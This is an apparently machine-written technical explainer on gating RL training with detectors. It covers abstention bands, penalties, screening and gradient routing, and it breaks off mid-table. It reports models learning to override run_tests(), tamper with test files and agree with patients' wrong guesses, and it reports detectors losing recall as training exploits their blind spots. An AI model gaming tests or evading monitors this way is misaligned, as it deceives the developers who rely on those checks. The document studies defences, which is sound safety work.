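# Abstention bands and fallback rules for training interventions gated by a classifier

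## What a classifier-gated intervention is

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a little at a time in response to examples. Some examples lead the model to learn things the developers do not want. A classifier-gated intervention handles those examples during training. A second system, the detector, scores each example for some unwanted property, and a rule called the gate turns the score into a decision about the update. If the score is high, the gate may reduce the example's reward, remove the example from the update (screening), or confine its influence to parameters that the developers delete afterwards (gradient routing).

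The detector may be an ordinary text classifier, a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) or a judge (another language model prompted to give a grade). All of these make mistakes. Some mistakes have extreme scores, and a small change in the threshold doesn't fix them. Others have scores in the middle of the range, where examples with and without the unwanted property score about the same. The gate can abstain on examples in that range instead of guessing.

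### One training step

When a model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, an automatic grader rewards some of its attempts, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. If the grader has a loophole, the model can learn to earn high reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built an example from LeetCode programming problems. Their grader checks a solution by calling a function named run_tests(), and a response that contains its own version of run_tests() overrides the real one. Nothing in the prompt invites this, but Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, learned to do it in every unmonitored run on the standard problem set. Below, a "rigged" rollout is an attempt that tampers with its tests.

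Wong and colleagues start each training step by sampling 16 problems and having the model attempt each one 16 times, which gives a batch of 256 rollouts in 16 groups. The grader then gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so a passing rollout gets 3.5 even if it is rigged.

The next job is to turn rewards into an update. Most of the experiments on gated training use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem. Its advantage is

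advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four rollouts in a group solve the problem, two rig the tests, and ten compile but fail. The mean reward is 1.625. All six passing rollouts get an advantage of about +1.29, so the two rigged ones are reinforced as strongly as the four real solutions. The ten failures get about −0.77.

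The detector scores all 256 rollouts for rigging. Suppose the gate subtracts 3.0 from the reward of any rollout with a high enough score, and in this group it catches both rigged ones. Their reward drops to 0.5, the group mean drops to 1.25, and their advantage becomes −0.58. The advantage of the four real solutions rises from +1.29 to +1.73, although the gate did not change their rewards. Under GRPO, a decision about one rollout, right or wrong, also changes the advantages of the other fifteen through the group mean.

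Finally, the optimiser updates the weights and the next step begins. A gate can also act here, leaving the rewards unchanged. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training step in which the trainer samples rollouts, flags some of them, computes advantages with the flagged ones left out of the group mean, and then lets the flagged ones update only the removable parameters.

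### Three zones and two errors

A gate with one threshold sorts rollouts into two groups, and adding a second threshold creates a third. Scores above the upper threshold form the act zone, where the intervention applies. Scores below the lower threshold form the clean zone, where the gate treats the rollout as free of rigging. Scores between the two thresholds form the abstention band, where the gate assigns the rollout to neither category and a fallback rule determines what happens to it.

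Suppose the detector's scores run from 0 to 1, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5, and a batch divides as follows. The counts are invented.

| | Act zone (above 0.5) | Abstention band (0.1 to 0.5) | Clean zone (below 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged | 20 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Not rigged | 4 | 28 | 192 | 224 |
| All rollouts | 24 | 36 | 196 | 256 |

The gate can make two kinds of error. False routing is applying the intervention to a rollout that is not rigged, whether the intervention is a penalty, screening or gradient routing proper. This happens four times in the act zone. Inaction is failing to apply the intervention to a rollout that is rigged, which happens four times in the clean zone. The fallback rule determines which error the band adds. If the rule is to intervene anyway, the batch ends up with 32 false routings and 4 inactions. If it is to train as normal, the batch ends up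 with 4 false routings and 12 inactions.

The quantities that describe a detector all come from the same table:

- The **base rate** is the share of current rollouts that are rigged: 32 of 256, or 12.5%.
- **Recall** is the share of rigged rollouts that the detector flags. At the upper threshold it is 20 of 32, or 62.5%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of unrigged rollouts that the detector flags: 4 of 224, or 1.8%.
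- **Precision** is the share of flagged rollouts that are in fact rigged: 20 of 24, or 83%.

Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table. Precision uses both, so it changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same.

A detector is calibrated if the probabilities it outputs match the frequencies a checker would observe. Of the 36 rollouts in the band, 8 are rigged, so a calibrated detector's scores there should average about 0.22. Many detectors are not calibrated, and some do not output probabilities. The judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments gives whole-number marks out of ten, and a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of rigging. Wong and colleagues found the judge hard to calibrate and instead set its threshold by false positive rate on labelled examples. This gave them only coarse control, because whole-number marks allow only a few different thresholds.

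Good ranking does not imply calibration either. Papers often report a detector's AUC, the chance that a random rigged example scores above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. Squaring every score would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration. The distinction matters when a band edge such as 0.1 is meant as a probability.

Two further quantities come from the theory of selective prediction, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a classifier f paired with a selection function g, which equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. For the gate, g is 0 inside the band and 1 outside it. **Coverage** is the average of g, or the share of rollouts on which the gate commits, which here is 220 of 256 (86%). **Selective risk** is the error rate on those 220 rollouts, which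 here is 8 of 220 (3.6%).

Suppose a yes-or-no gate with a single threshold of 0.3 runs on the same batch, and 5 of the 8 rigged rollouts in the band and 7 of the 28 others score above the threshold. The gate makes 11 false routings and 7 inactions in total, so its coverage is 100% and its risk is 18 in 256, or 7.0%. Widening the band lowers both risk and coverage here, and the risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes choosing a point on the curve either by capping the risk and maximising coverage or by fixing a minimum coverage and minimising the risk.

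The fall from 7.0% to 3.6% does not show that the harm halved, because selective risk leaves out the 36 rollouts in the band, which the fallback rule must still handle. The usual error rate also treats a false routing and an inaction as equally bad, though one may be worse than the other. The developers cannot see which rollouts belong in the "rigged" row, so they have to estimate those counts from an audit, a reliable labelling of a random sample.

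The number of rollouts that land in the middle depends heavily on the detector and on how familiar the material is. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for coding agents that cheat their tests. Their best combination caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate on programming problems it had not seen. With that accuracy, few rollouts would land in the middle. But one component of that combination had an AUC of 0.987 on those problems and only 0.634 on a different coding benchmark, so a band that holds few rollouts on the validation set may hold many elsewhere.

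An abstention band cannot catch every detector error. Ward and colleagues deliberately gave their detectors blind spots, forms of hacking that the detector never flags. If such rollouts score near zero, they fall in the clean zone with the honest ones, and modestly widening the band will not capture them.

### Why a gate differs from a filter

The same detector could be run on a finished model to block bad outputs before users see them. Each error would then let through one bad output or withhold one good one without changing the model, whereas errors during training affect the model's weights.

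If the fallback rule is to train as normal, the 12 rigged rollouts outside the act zone each keep their reward of 3.5. In a group like the one above, that is well over the mean, so the update makes similar rollouts more likely and reinforces whatever kept their classifier scores low. The 20 rollouts in the act zone lose their reward and become rarer. If the 20 shrink to 10 after some steps and the 12 grow to 18, rigging falls modestly, from 32 rollouts to 28, but recall falls from 62.5% to 36% with no change to the detector. False routing also affects later rollouts, because a penalty on a real solution teaches the model to avoid whatever that solution did.

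Jiang and colleagues describe the general problem as a feedback loop, in which optimisation changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply some mathematics for one half of it. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, the verifier, supplies the reward.) They divide responses into correct ones G, hacks that the verifier accepts H, and rejected ones N. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. For each class, let s be the average direction in weight space that makes its responses more likely. Then q grows exactly when

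(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures whether the push that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones, and it can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative and is proportional to q, so the more hacks there already are among the accepted responses, the more easily their share keeps growing, other things being equal. This happens because the model generates its own training data.

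A rigged rollout that passes the gate with its reward intact is an accepted hack in this sense, so the result should broadly apply here, though not exactly. Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth flow without sampling noise, and they assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, whereas a gate with false routing rejects some. The condition can also hold at one step and fail at a later one.

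Measurements also support this, but they are harder to interpret. In another environment, Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies, where inventing facts raised the reward. Their probe had 68% recall on its training dataset but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged as reward hacking became common. Some of that gap probably comes from having trained the probe on different material, and the two figures aren't enough to separate this from the effect of the loop.

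The full loop requires a model that generates its own training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates a fixed dataset, a gate's errors still alter the weights but don't change the examples in later batches. Ward and colleagues rely on this difference when they train part of their model directly in the form they mean to deploy. They accept a little misbehaviour in the data if the dataset is fixed, but warn that in reinforcement learning the same misbehaviour could become more prevalent as training goes on.

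### The gates that researchers have tested

Almost no published gate has an abstention band. Wong and colleagues convert probe and judge scores into yes-or-no flags, usually setting the threshold at a 5% false positive rate. Ward and colleagues' detector outputs a binary label directly, and they caution that an unflagged rollout is not necessarily clean. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment built around arithmetic puzzles, applies a flat penalty whenever hacking is detected. Parekh and Goyal's *Drop the Act* (2026) targets a different behaviour, reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer. It also uses a single threshold, and gives zero reward and zero advantage to any rollout that reaches it.

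Some gates use no threshold. Jiang and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the detector's score, and Wong and colleagues include a version of this among their comparisons. Uncertain cases then receive an intermediate penalty, with no abstention. The closest example of an explicit abstention band is in pretraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put text on which the classifier is not confident into a third, unlabelled class.

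So the evidence about bands is mostly indirect, but there is more of it than this list suggests. Wong and colleagues ran probes at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Rollouts that score between the 10% threshold and the stricter 1% threshold receive the intervention under the looser gate and normal training under the stricter one. Comparing those two runs therefore amounts to comparing two fallback rules for a band with those edges. This kind of sweep cannot test a third treatment, such as giving the uncertain rollouts half weight or sending them to a human for labelling.

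## Penalising or dropping flagged examples when the detector errs

Penalties and screening both remove the reward from a flagged rollout. Screening only stops the model from learning from the rollout, while a penalty can also push the model away from what the rollout did. Penalties are therefore more effective than screening when the flag is right, but more harmful when it is wrong.

### What each intervention does to the update

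A penalty lowers the reward of each flagged rollout before the trainer computes advantages over the whole group. Wong and colleagues normally subtract 3.0. With screening, the trainer instead leaves flagged rollouts out of the group's mean and standard deviation and sets their part of the policy-gradient loss to zero. The flagged text still counts towards the KL term, which holds the model near its starting point, so that the term's effect stays comparable between runs with and without screening.

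In the earlier group of 16, four rollouts solved the problem, two rigged the tests and ten failed. If the detector catches both rigged rollouts and nothing else, the advantages are:

| | No gate | Penalty of 3.0 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Rigged rollout | +1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Honest failure | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.63 |

Now suppose the detector also flags one of the four real solutions. Under a penalty, its reward drops to 0.5 and its advantage to −0.48, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. Under screening, its advantage is zero and the model loses one good example. A false flag on an honest failure is worse under a penalty. The reward drops from 0.5 to −2.5 and the advantage to −2.25, the largest in magnitude in the group, even though the answer was merely wrong.

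A missed hack keeps its reward of 3.5 under either intervention and gets the same advantage as a real solution. Screening also shrinks the groups. If all the remaining examples in a group have the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem at that step.

### The comparison on LeetCode problems

Wong and colleagues compared the two interventions in a preliminary round in 2025 and again in a larger one in 2026. Both rounds used the LeetCode setup with the run_tests() loophole. They counted a rollout as a hack only if it overrode the tests, passed its own tests and failed the real ones.

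The 2025 round ran for 200 steps with three random seeds per setting. It used four kinds of detector: the true labels, the true labels with some randomly flipped to lower accuracy to 90% or 70%, a linear probe trained on hacks from the same environment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 prompted as a judge. With no gate, the trained model hacked about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still overrode the tests.

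| Detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | About 0% hacking; better coding than a model trained without the loophole | 0.9% hacking; coding also better than that model's |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 15% hacking on average; one run of three broke out | Weaker protection than the penalty, less damage to coding |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | Better protection than screening, more damage to coding | Weaker protection, less damage to coding |
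| Probe, about 80% accurate during training | 0% hacking; no run broke out | One run of three broke out |
| Judge, about 50% accurate during training | Some protection; marked damage to coding | Two runs of three broke out; marked damage to coding |

Across these settings, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did, with hacking rising above 20% in one penalty run and four screening runs. But screening did less harm to learning, leaving the model solving 2.3 percentage points more problems at equal detector accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A plausible reason is that GRPO gives one advantage to the whole response, so a penalty on a correct solution discourages everything in it.

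Three seeds are very few here, because most runs either stayed clean or rose to 40–60% hacking, and one unlucky run can bring the average to 15%.

The 2026 round, which used ten seeds and 400 steps, had less encouraging results. Most runs still hacked despite penalties based on a probe or a judge. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. The detectors also differed, which affects the comparison. This probe was trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy, and its training data did not include the loophole. At its usual threshold, it caught 51% of hacks on held-out coding responses. The judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67%.

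### Perfect labels that miss the behaviour

The larger round also changed the result for screening with true labels. Hacking emerged in four of the ten seeds, even though the gate removed every hack from every update. The 0.9% figure from the 2025 round was an early sign of the same problem.

Wong and colleagues trace the failure to their definition of a hack. A rollout that overrides the tests but also solves the problem is not a hack under that definition, so it passes the gate with a reward of 3.5, and the update reinforces the override along with the solution. Rollouts that override the tests but fail even their own version of them also pass. In the run they plot, these two kinds came to make up most of the rollouts that passed the gate. The model was learning to write run_tests() from examples that the gate had correctly let through, and nothing in the update discouraged the actual hacks.

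A penalty with the same labels did better in the 2025 round, because each hack that scores below its group's average pushes the model away from overriding the tests. For screening, the remedy is a broader detector, which Wong and colleagues pair with a low threshold so that the gate also drops many of the attempted hacks. Some of those drops count as false routing under the strict definition but are still useful, so researchers need to define the unwanted property before they measure error rates or set a threshold.

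### Why a less accurate detector can work better

In the 2025 round, the probe was right about 80% of the time, and hacking took off in none of the runs that used it to assign penalties. Hacking did take off when the penalties came from a 90% accurate detector with random errors. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it combines misses and false flags. Early in a run, when hacks are well under 1% of rollouts, it measures almost nothing except false flags. A detector could be 80% accurate while catching every hack and wrongly flagging a fifth of honest attempts, and the model would never gain from hacking under it. The 90% accurate detector lets a tenth of hacks keep their full reward throughout training.

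The probe's false flags may even have helped. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe was detecting precursors of hacking, though they did not confirm this. Similarly, many of their first judge's apparent mistakes were flags on rollouts that did tamper with the tests. On held-out examples, the judge was 67% accurate at identifying hacks, but 84% accurate when attempted hacks counted as well.

A detector's errors can also do more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. In the ten-seed round, detectors with random errors at 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real probe and judge, even where the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. The real detectors' accuracy fell during training as the model learned the pattern in their errors, which random errors don't have. A comparison of two judges supports this. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both caught 67% of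 hacks on the validation set at similar false positive rates, but models trained against them ended up solving 12.7% and 19.4% of problems respectively.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach the same view from a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers that the model can learn to produce may stall training or make it collapse, sometimes even if such errors were rare at the start. The clearest case in the survey is an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python". The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. For a gate, a missed hack is the equivalent of a wrongly accepted answer, so ten misses that share a phrase or a layout are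 more dangerous than ten scattered ones. An error rate measured before training does not distinguish the two cases.

### When the penalty is too small

The penalty run that broke out with the 90% accurate detector shows how a mostly correct gate can still reward hacking. From about step 50 a few hacks slipped through, and by about step 100 hacks made up some 20% of rollouts. The detector was still catching nine in ten. A caught hack earned 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, so the average was

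0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that compiled but failed earned 0.5. On a problem that the model could not solve, hacking was the better bet.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let m be the miss rate (one minus recall) and P the penalty. A hack earns 3.5 − P(1 − m) on average. For that to be less than 0.5,

P > 3 / (1 − m)

If the detector misses 10% of hacks, the penalty must exceed 3.33 for a hack to earn less on average than an honest failure. A penalty of 3, equal to the reward for passing, is never enough, because even if the detector catches every hack, a hack earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure. With half that penalty, a hack would still earn 2.0 under perfect recall. Wong and colleagues tried half weight in the ten-seed round, and it did not reduce hacking. After the earlier failure, they proposed a penalty of 4.0, which would lower the average reward for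 a hack to −0.10 at a 10% miss rate.

A larger penalty does more harm each time the detector flags an honest answer. The next table applies the formula to the 90% accurate detector and to the detectors from the ten-seed round, using their error rates on held-out coding responses.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Smallest sufficient penalty | Reward of a falsely flagged correct answer | Average loss per correct answer |
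|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 3.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 4.46 | −0.96 | 0.16 |
| Deception probe, usual threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 5.88 | −2.38 | 0.56 |
| Deception probe, lower threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 3.41 | 0.09 | 1.35 |

In every row, a falsely flagged correct answer earns less than an honest failure. Lowering the probe's threshold allows a much smaller penalty, but the penalty then falls on four times as many clean rollouts, so the average loss more than doubles.

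The last two rows also show that a nominal error rate can transfer badly. Wong and colleagues had set those thresholds for false positive rates of 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data, but on coding responses the 10% threshold produced a rate of almost 40%. At the strictest threshold, nominally 1%, the probe caught only 13% of hacks. About three quarters of the hacks and 39% of the clean responses therefore scored between the strictest and loosest thresholds. Penalties with low recall failed in training and those with higher recall suppressed hacking better, which is some evidence for intervening on scores between those thresholds.

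Comparing a hack with an honest failure is a simplification, because GRPO compares each rollout with its group, and some honest attempts succeed. Let s be the share of honest attempts that solve the problem and f the false positive rate. An honest attempt then earns 0.5 + 3s − Pf on average. Wong and colleagues put this at about 1.25 for their 90% accurate detector, which matches s = 0.35, f = 0.1 and P = 3. Hacking earns less than honest effort when

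P(1 − m − f) > 3(1 − s)

At a penalty of 3 this reduces to s > m + f, so the solve rate has to exceed the sum of the two error rates. For the 90% accurate detector that sum is 20%, which is also the untrained model's average solve rate on the standard training problems. On problems with a lower solve rate, hacking had a higher expected reward than trying to solve them. This is one reason easier problems help. When Wong and colleagues moved to a training set with a 49% starting solve rate, hacking became less frequent with and without a monitor, and the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%.

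The quantity 1 − m − f, recall minus the false positive rate, is Youden's index, usually written J. It is central to the theory of GRPO with noisy rewards in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). The theory treats training as a kind of natural selection in which a type of response becomes more common if it does better than the group average. If responses are only good or bad and errors are purely random, good responses come to dominate whenever J is above zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, the turning point was at J = 0, as the theory predicts.

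A gate with 10% random errors in each direction has J = 0.8, so this theory predicts that training should favour real solutions over hacks. Hacking emerged anyway, probably because the responses included honest failures as well as hacks and solutions. Honest failures earned less reward than hacks and made up much of the group on hard problems, so hacks could score above the group average while still scoring below solutions. Rad and colleagues' model also assumes that correct answers turn up at least occasionally. If they never do, the group contains nothing better than a hack to reinforce.

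Because advantages are normalised within the group, a single missed hack matters more than it would appear from the averages. If no rollout solves a problem and the gate catches every hack, all 16 rollouts earn 0.5 and all advantages are zero, so a penalty of 3 does not discourage hacking. If the gate misses one hack, that hack gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen rollouts, including any caught hacks, get −0.26. A penalty above 3 would at least give caught hacks a lower reward than honest failures.

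This works only up to a point. In the ten-seed round, Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty weight to 6.0 and made the penalty proportional to the detector's score, so most rollouts lost some reward (applying the penalty only above a minimum score is one way to avoid this). In 40% of those runs, the model stopped trying to solve problems. It wrote, for example, a function that simply returned its input. The probe did not flag such answers, so they outscored honest failures that it did flag. The average penalty had come close to the reward for a correct solution, which left the model little reason to find one.

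### When screening removes too much

Screening has no penalty that can be increased to offset missed hacks. A caught hack contributes zero, while a missed one contributes a positive advantage if its reward is above the average of the remaining samples. Training with any detector that misses some hacks therefore still reinforces hacking on average, though more weakly. Under Rad and colleagues' selection rule, hacking would keep spreading, though slowly if recall is high. This fits the 2025 result that hacking broke out more often in screening runs.

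The problem becomes severe once hacks are common. Suppose a batch of 256 rollouts contains 154 hacks, and the detector has a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The gate drops about 108 hacks and 5 honest rollouts, leaving 143 rollouts. About 46 of these are hacks, so the share of hacks falls from 60% to 32%. But the update reinforces rollouts that earn high reward. If one in five honest attempts succeeds, the remaining rollouts include about 19 real solutions, so hacks make up roughly 70% of what the update reinforces. Dropping examples also shrinks the effective batch by 44%, and the 108 dropped hacks do nothing to discourage hacking.

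A penalty of 3 would also fail on this batch, because the two error rates add up to 0.35 and the solve rate is 0.2. A penalty of 4 would work, because the average hack would earn 0.7 and the average honest attempt 0.9.

Wong and colleagues saw the screening failure in their 2025 round. In one run with the probe, the gate was eventually dropping more than half of the rollouts, and the hacks that got through dominated the updates. In a run with the judge, responses grew past 1,000 tokens, where the judge was unreliable, and hacks eventually made up nearly all of the unscreened rollouts.

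Screening that drops many honest rollouts can still improve the mix if it catches enough hacks, because it multiplies the ratio of hacks to honest rollouts by (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate). In the batch above, this factor is 0.32. Wong and colleagues tested a much looser gate in a medical chat environment, where the hack is to agree with a patient's wrong guess. At the original threshold, their probe caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of clean answers, giving a factor of 0.91, which barely changes the mix. Lowering the threshold raised recall to 75% and the false positive rate to 48%, for a factor of 0.48. Combining the lower threshold with screening and an easier set of questions reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

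This is the best evidence so far that a screening gate can drop many clean examples and still work. However, all three changes contributed, so the result can't be attributed to the threshold alone. The hack in that setting also received only half the reward of a correct answer, which makes it easier to suppress than one that receives the full reward. Wong and colleagues recommend screening mainly when the detector is a probe, because penalties taught the model to alter the activations that the probe reads.

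### Penalties and an offline filter in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* tests both approaches with a detector that makes no errors. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the puzzle or the test file. Comparing the files before and after each attempt catches any tampering. The mitigation experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated. After reinforcement learning with no mitigation, the model cheated more than 96% of the time.

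A real solution received a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a detected hack 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better, while the rate of real solutions recovered and kept rising. Even with the largest penalty, a hack received a higher reward than a failure, so none of the penalties met the condition derived above for problems that the model can't solve. They probably worked because the model could solve many of these puzzles and a real solution still received the highest reward. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other coding tasks, from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

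Instructions in the prompt not to tamper with the tests suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but the rate of real solutions fell to zero with strict wording and settled at only about 40% with milder wording.

The best result came from removing every cheating example from the imitation data and then running the same reinforcement learning with no penalty. Hacking stayed near zero and the rate of real solutions reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. Removing the examples is also a form of screening, but the developers do it once, on a fixed dataset, so they can use an exact, resource-intensive check on each example.

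Cleaning the imitation data worked here because the model had learned to cheat from those examples. When the same model went straight into reinforcement learning, it did not cheat. But two of the eight models in the study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, discovered cheating during reinforcement learning with no examples to copy, as Qwen3-4B did on the LeetCode problems. Cleaning the imitation data cannot prevent that. The experiment also did not test a filter that misses some cases. The cheating examples originally made up 1.2% of the data, which was fewer than 200 examples. A filter with 70% recall would leave about 56 of them, and nobody has measured whether that is few enough to prevent cheating.

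## Routing flagged examples into removable parameters

Missed hacks can undermine both penalties and screening. Gradient routing can reduce this problem by confining updates from flagged examples to weights that the developers later delete. Examples that the detector misses still update all the weights, but in several experiments most of what the model learned from them ended up in the deleted weights as well. Where this happens, a missed example does less harm than under screening, so the gate can leave more examples undecided.

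Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. During backpropagation, the step that works out how each weight should change, they multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where a zero blocks an update and a one lets it through. In one test, they trained a small language model (28 million parameters) on children's stories and treated any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. They added neurons to the model, steered the updates from selected words in the labelled forest stories towards those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more of the unwanted knowledge than dropping the labelled stories and training on the rest. However, the model performed worse on the other stories, and its performance fell further as they routed more data.

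The same paper contains an early case of the fallback rule that later work relies on. An agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the supervisor could tell which one it had reached only in some episodes. Those episodes updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, and the remaining episodes updated the whole network as usual. The diamond module on its own still learned something useful with labels on as few as 1% of episodes, although this setting is much simpler than a language model.

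### Three zones in selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), has the clearest published abstention band. Before training, they designate one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units in each layer of their main models as removable, and nearly everything else as retained. Each training example then gets one of three treatments.

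| Zone | Forward pass | Removable weights | Retained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: confidently unwanted | Normal | Update | No update |
| Band: uncertain | Normal | Update | Update |
| Clean: confidently clean | Removable weights set to zero | No update | Update |

For an unwanted example, the trainer computes all the gradients but sets those of the retained weights to zero before the optimiser step. For a clean example, it switches off the removable weights, so the model trains in the form it will have after deletion. An uncertain example gets ordinary training. After training, the developers permanently set the removable weights to zero.

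Cloud and colleagues instead masked the gradients that flow back through a layer's outputs. This also changes the gradients of earlier layers, and it still lets unwanted examples update some of the weights that the developers keep. When Shilov and colleagues tried this older variant on Wikipedia, the finished model had about the same loss as a model trained on filtered data had a fifth of the way through training.

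SGTM defines three zones, but the experiments did not fill the band with examples that were hard to classify. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, all articles labelled as biology went to the act zone, a random 90% of the others went to the band, and the remaining 10% formed the clean zone. The results therefore show what happens when a large mixed pool of examples gets ordinary training, but they do not test a pair of thresholds on a score. They also show that the clean zone can be small, so a practitioner who wants to use SGTM needs a detector that can reliably clear only perhaps a tenth of the data.

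### Absorption and leakage

Ordinary training on an unlabelled, unwanted example often teaches the retained weights little. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they call absorption. Routing the labelled examples builds features in the removable weights, and those features are also active when the model processes an unlabelled example of the same kind. The model therefore already predicts the example fairly well, so the prediction error is small and the retained weights change less.

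This explanation holds only if the removable weights are on while the model processes the unlabelled example. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own expert network and runs only one expert at a time. Deleting the expert for the unwanted text, forest stories, removed nothing unless every forest story had a label. The same reasoning implies that an unwanted example in SGTM's clean zone is worse than one in the band. The removable weights are off for clean examples, so they absorb nothing and the whole update goes to weights that the developers keep.

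To measure how much unwanted knowledge gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. They left a chosen share of the Spanish text in the unlabelled pool and deleted the removable weights after training. They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to predict Spanish equally well:

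leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

A token is a word or part of a word, and loss measures how badly a model predicts the next one. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000. Dividing the second number by the first gives a leakage of about 0.007. Across runs with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02. Even with a leakage of 0.02, 287 million unlabelled tokens would have had the effect of fewer than 6 million. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on every unwanted example that the filter misses.

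Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although the removable part kept the same number of heads and hidden units and so made up a shrinking share of the network. These are all tiny models, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than a rigged solution is from a real one. The figures may also somewhat understate leakage, because deleting weights does some general damage, which raises the loss on Spanish and so counts as lower leakage. Shilov and colleagues correct for this damage elsewhere in the paper, but not in the leakage measurements.

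The evidence that absorption causes the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Shilov and colleagues compared the size of the updates that unmasked examples produced in each part of the network. The removable weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, as expected if absorption occurs. But the retained weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with leakage of about 1%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in small reinforcement-learning experiments and did not find a strong one.

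Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) provide some indirect support in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on Wikipedia, with SGTM switched on for different fractions of training. The more they used SGTM, the further articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment moved from other non-biology articles in the model's internal representations, although the routing rule treated both groups the same way. They suspect that the removable weights were absorbing biology from articles not labelled as biology.

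All the leakage figures come from labels that were missing at random, which is probably the easiest case. An unlabelled Spanish story looks just like a labelled one, whereas examples in a real abstention band got lower scores because they differ from those in the act zone. Cloud and colleagues have one result on this harder case. They routed only 20 virology-related tokens (words and word fragments) in a 700-million-parameter model, deleted the weights that had learned from them, and briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology documents. The loss on virology text remained 0.171 higher than before, even excluding the 20 routed tokens, compared with 0.032 higher for ordinary text. So absorption can extend to related material, but this result doesn't show how far.

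### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In their more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Each article had only one label, so articles about medicine or chemistry still contained plenty of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

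The next table converts each model's losses into training compute. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model trained on all the data could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute, so a high penalty is good for biology and bad for the other rows.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
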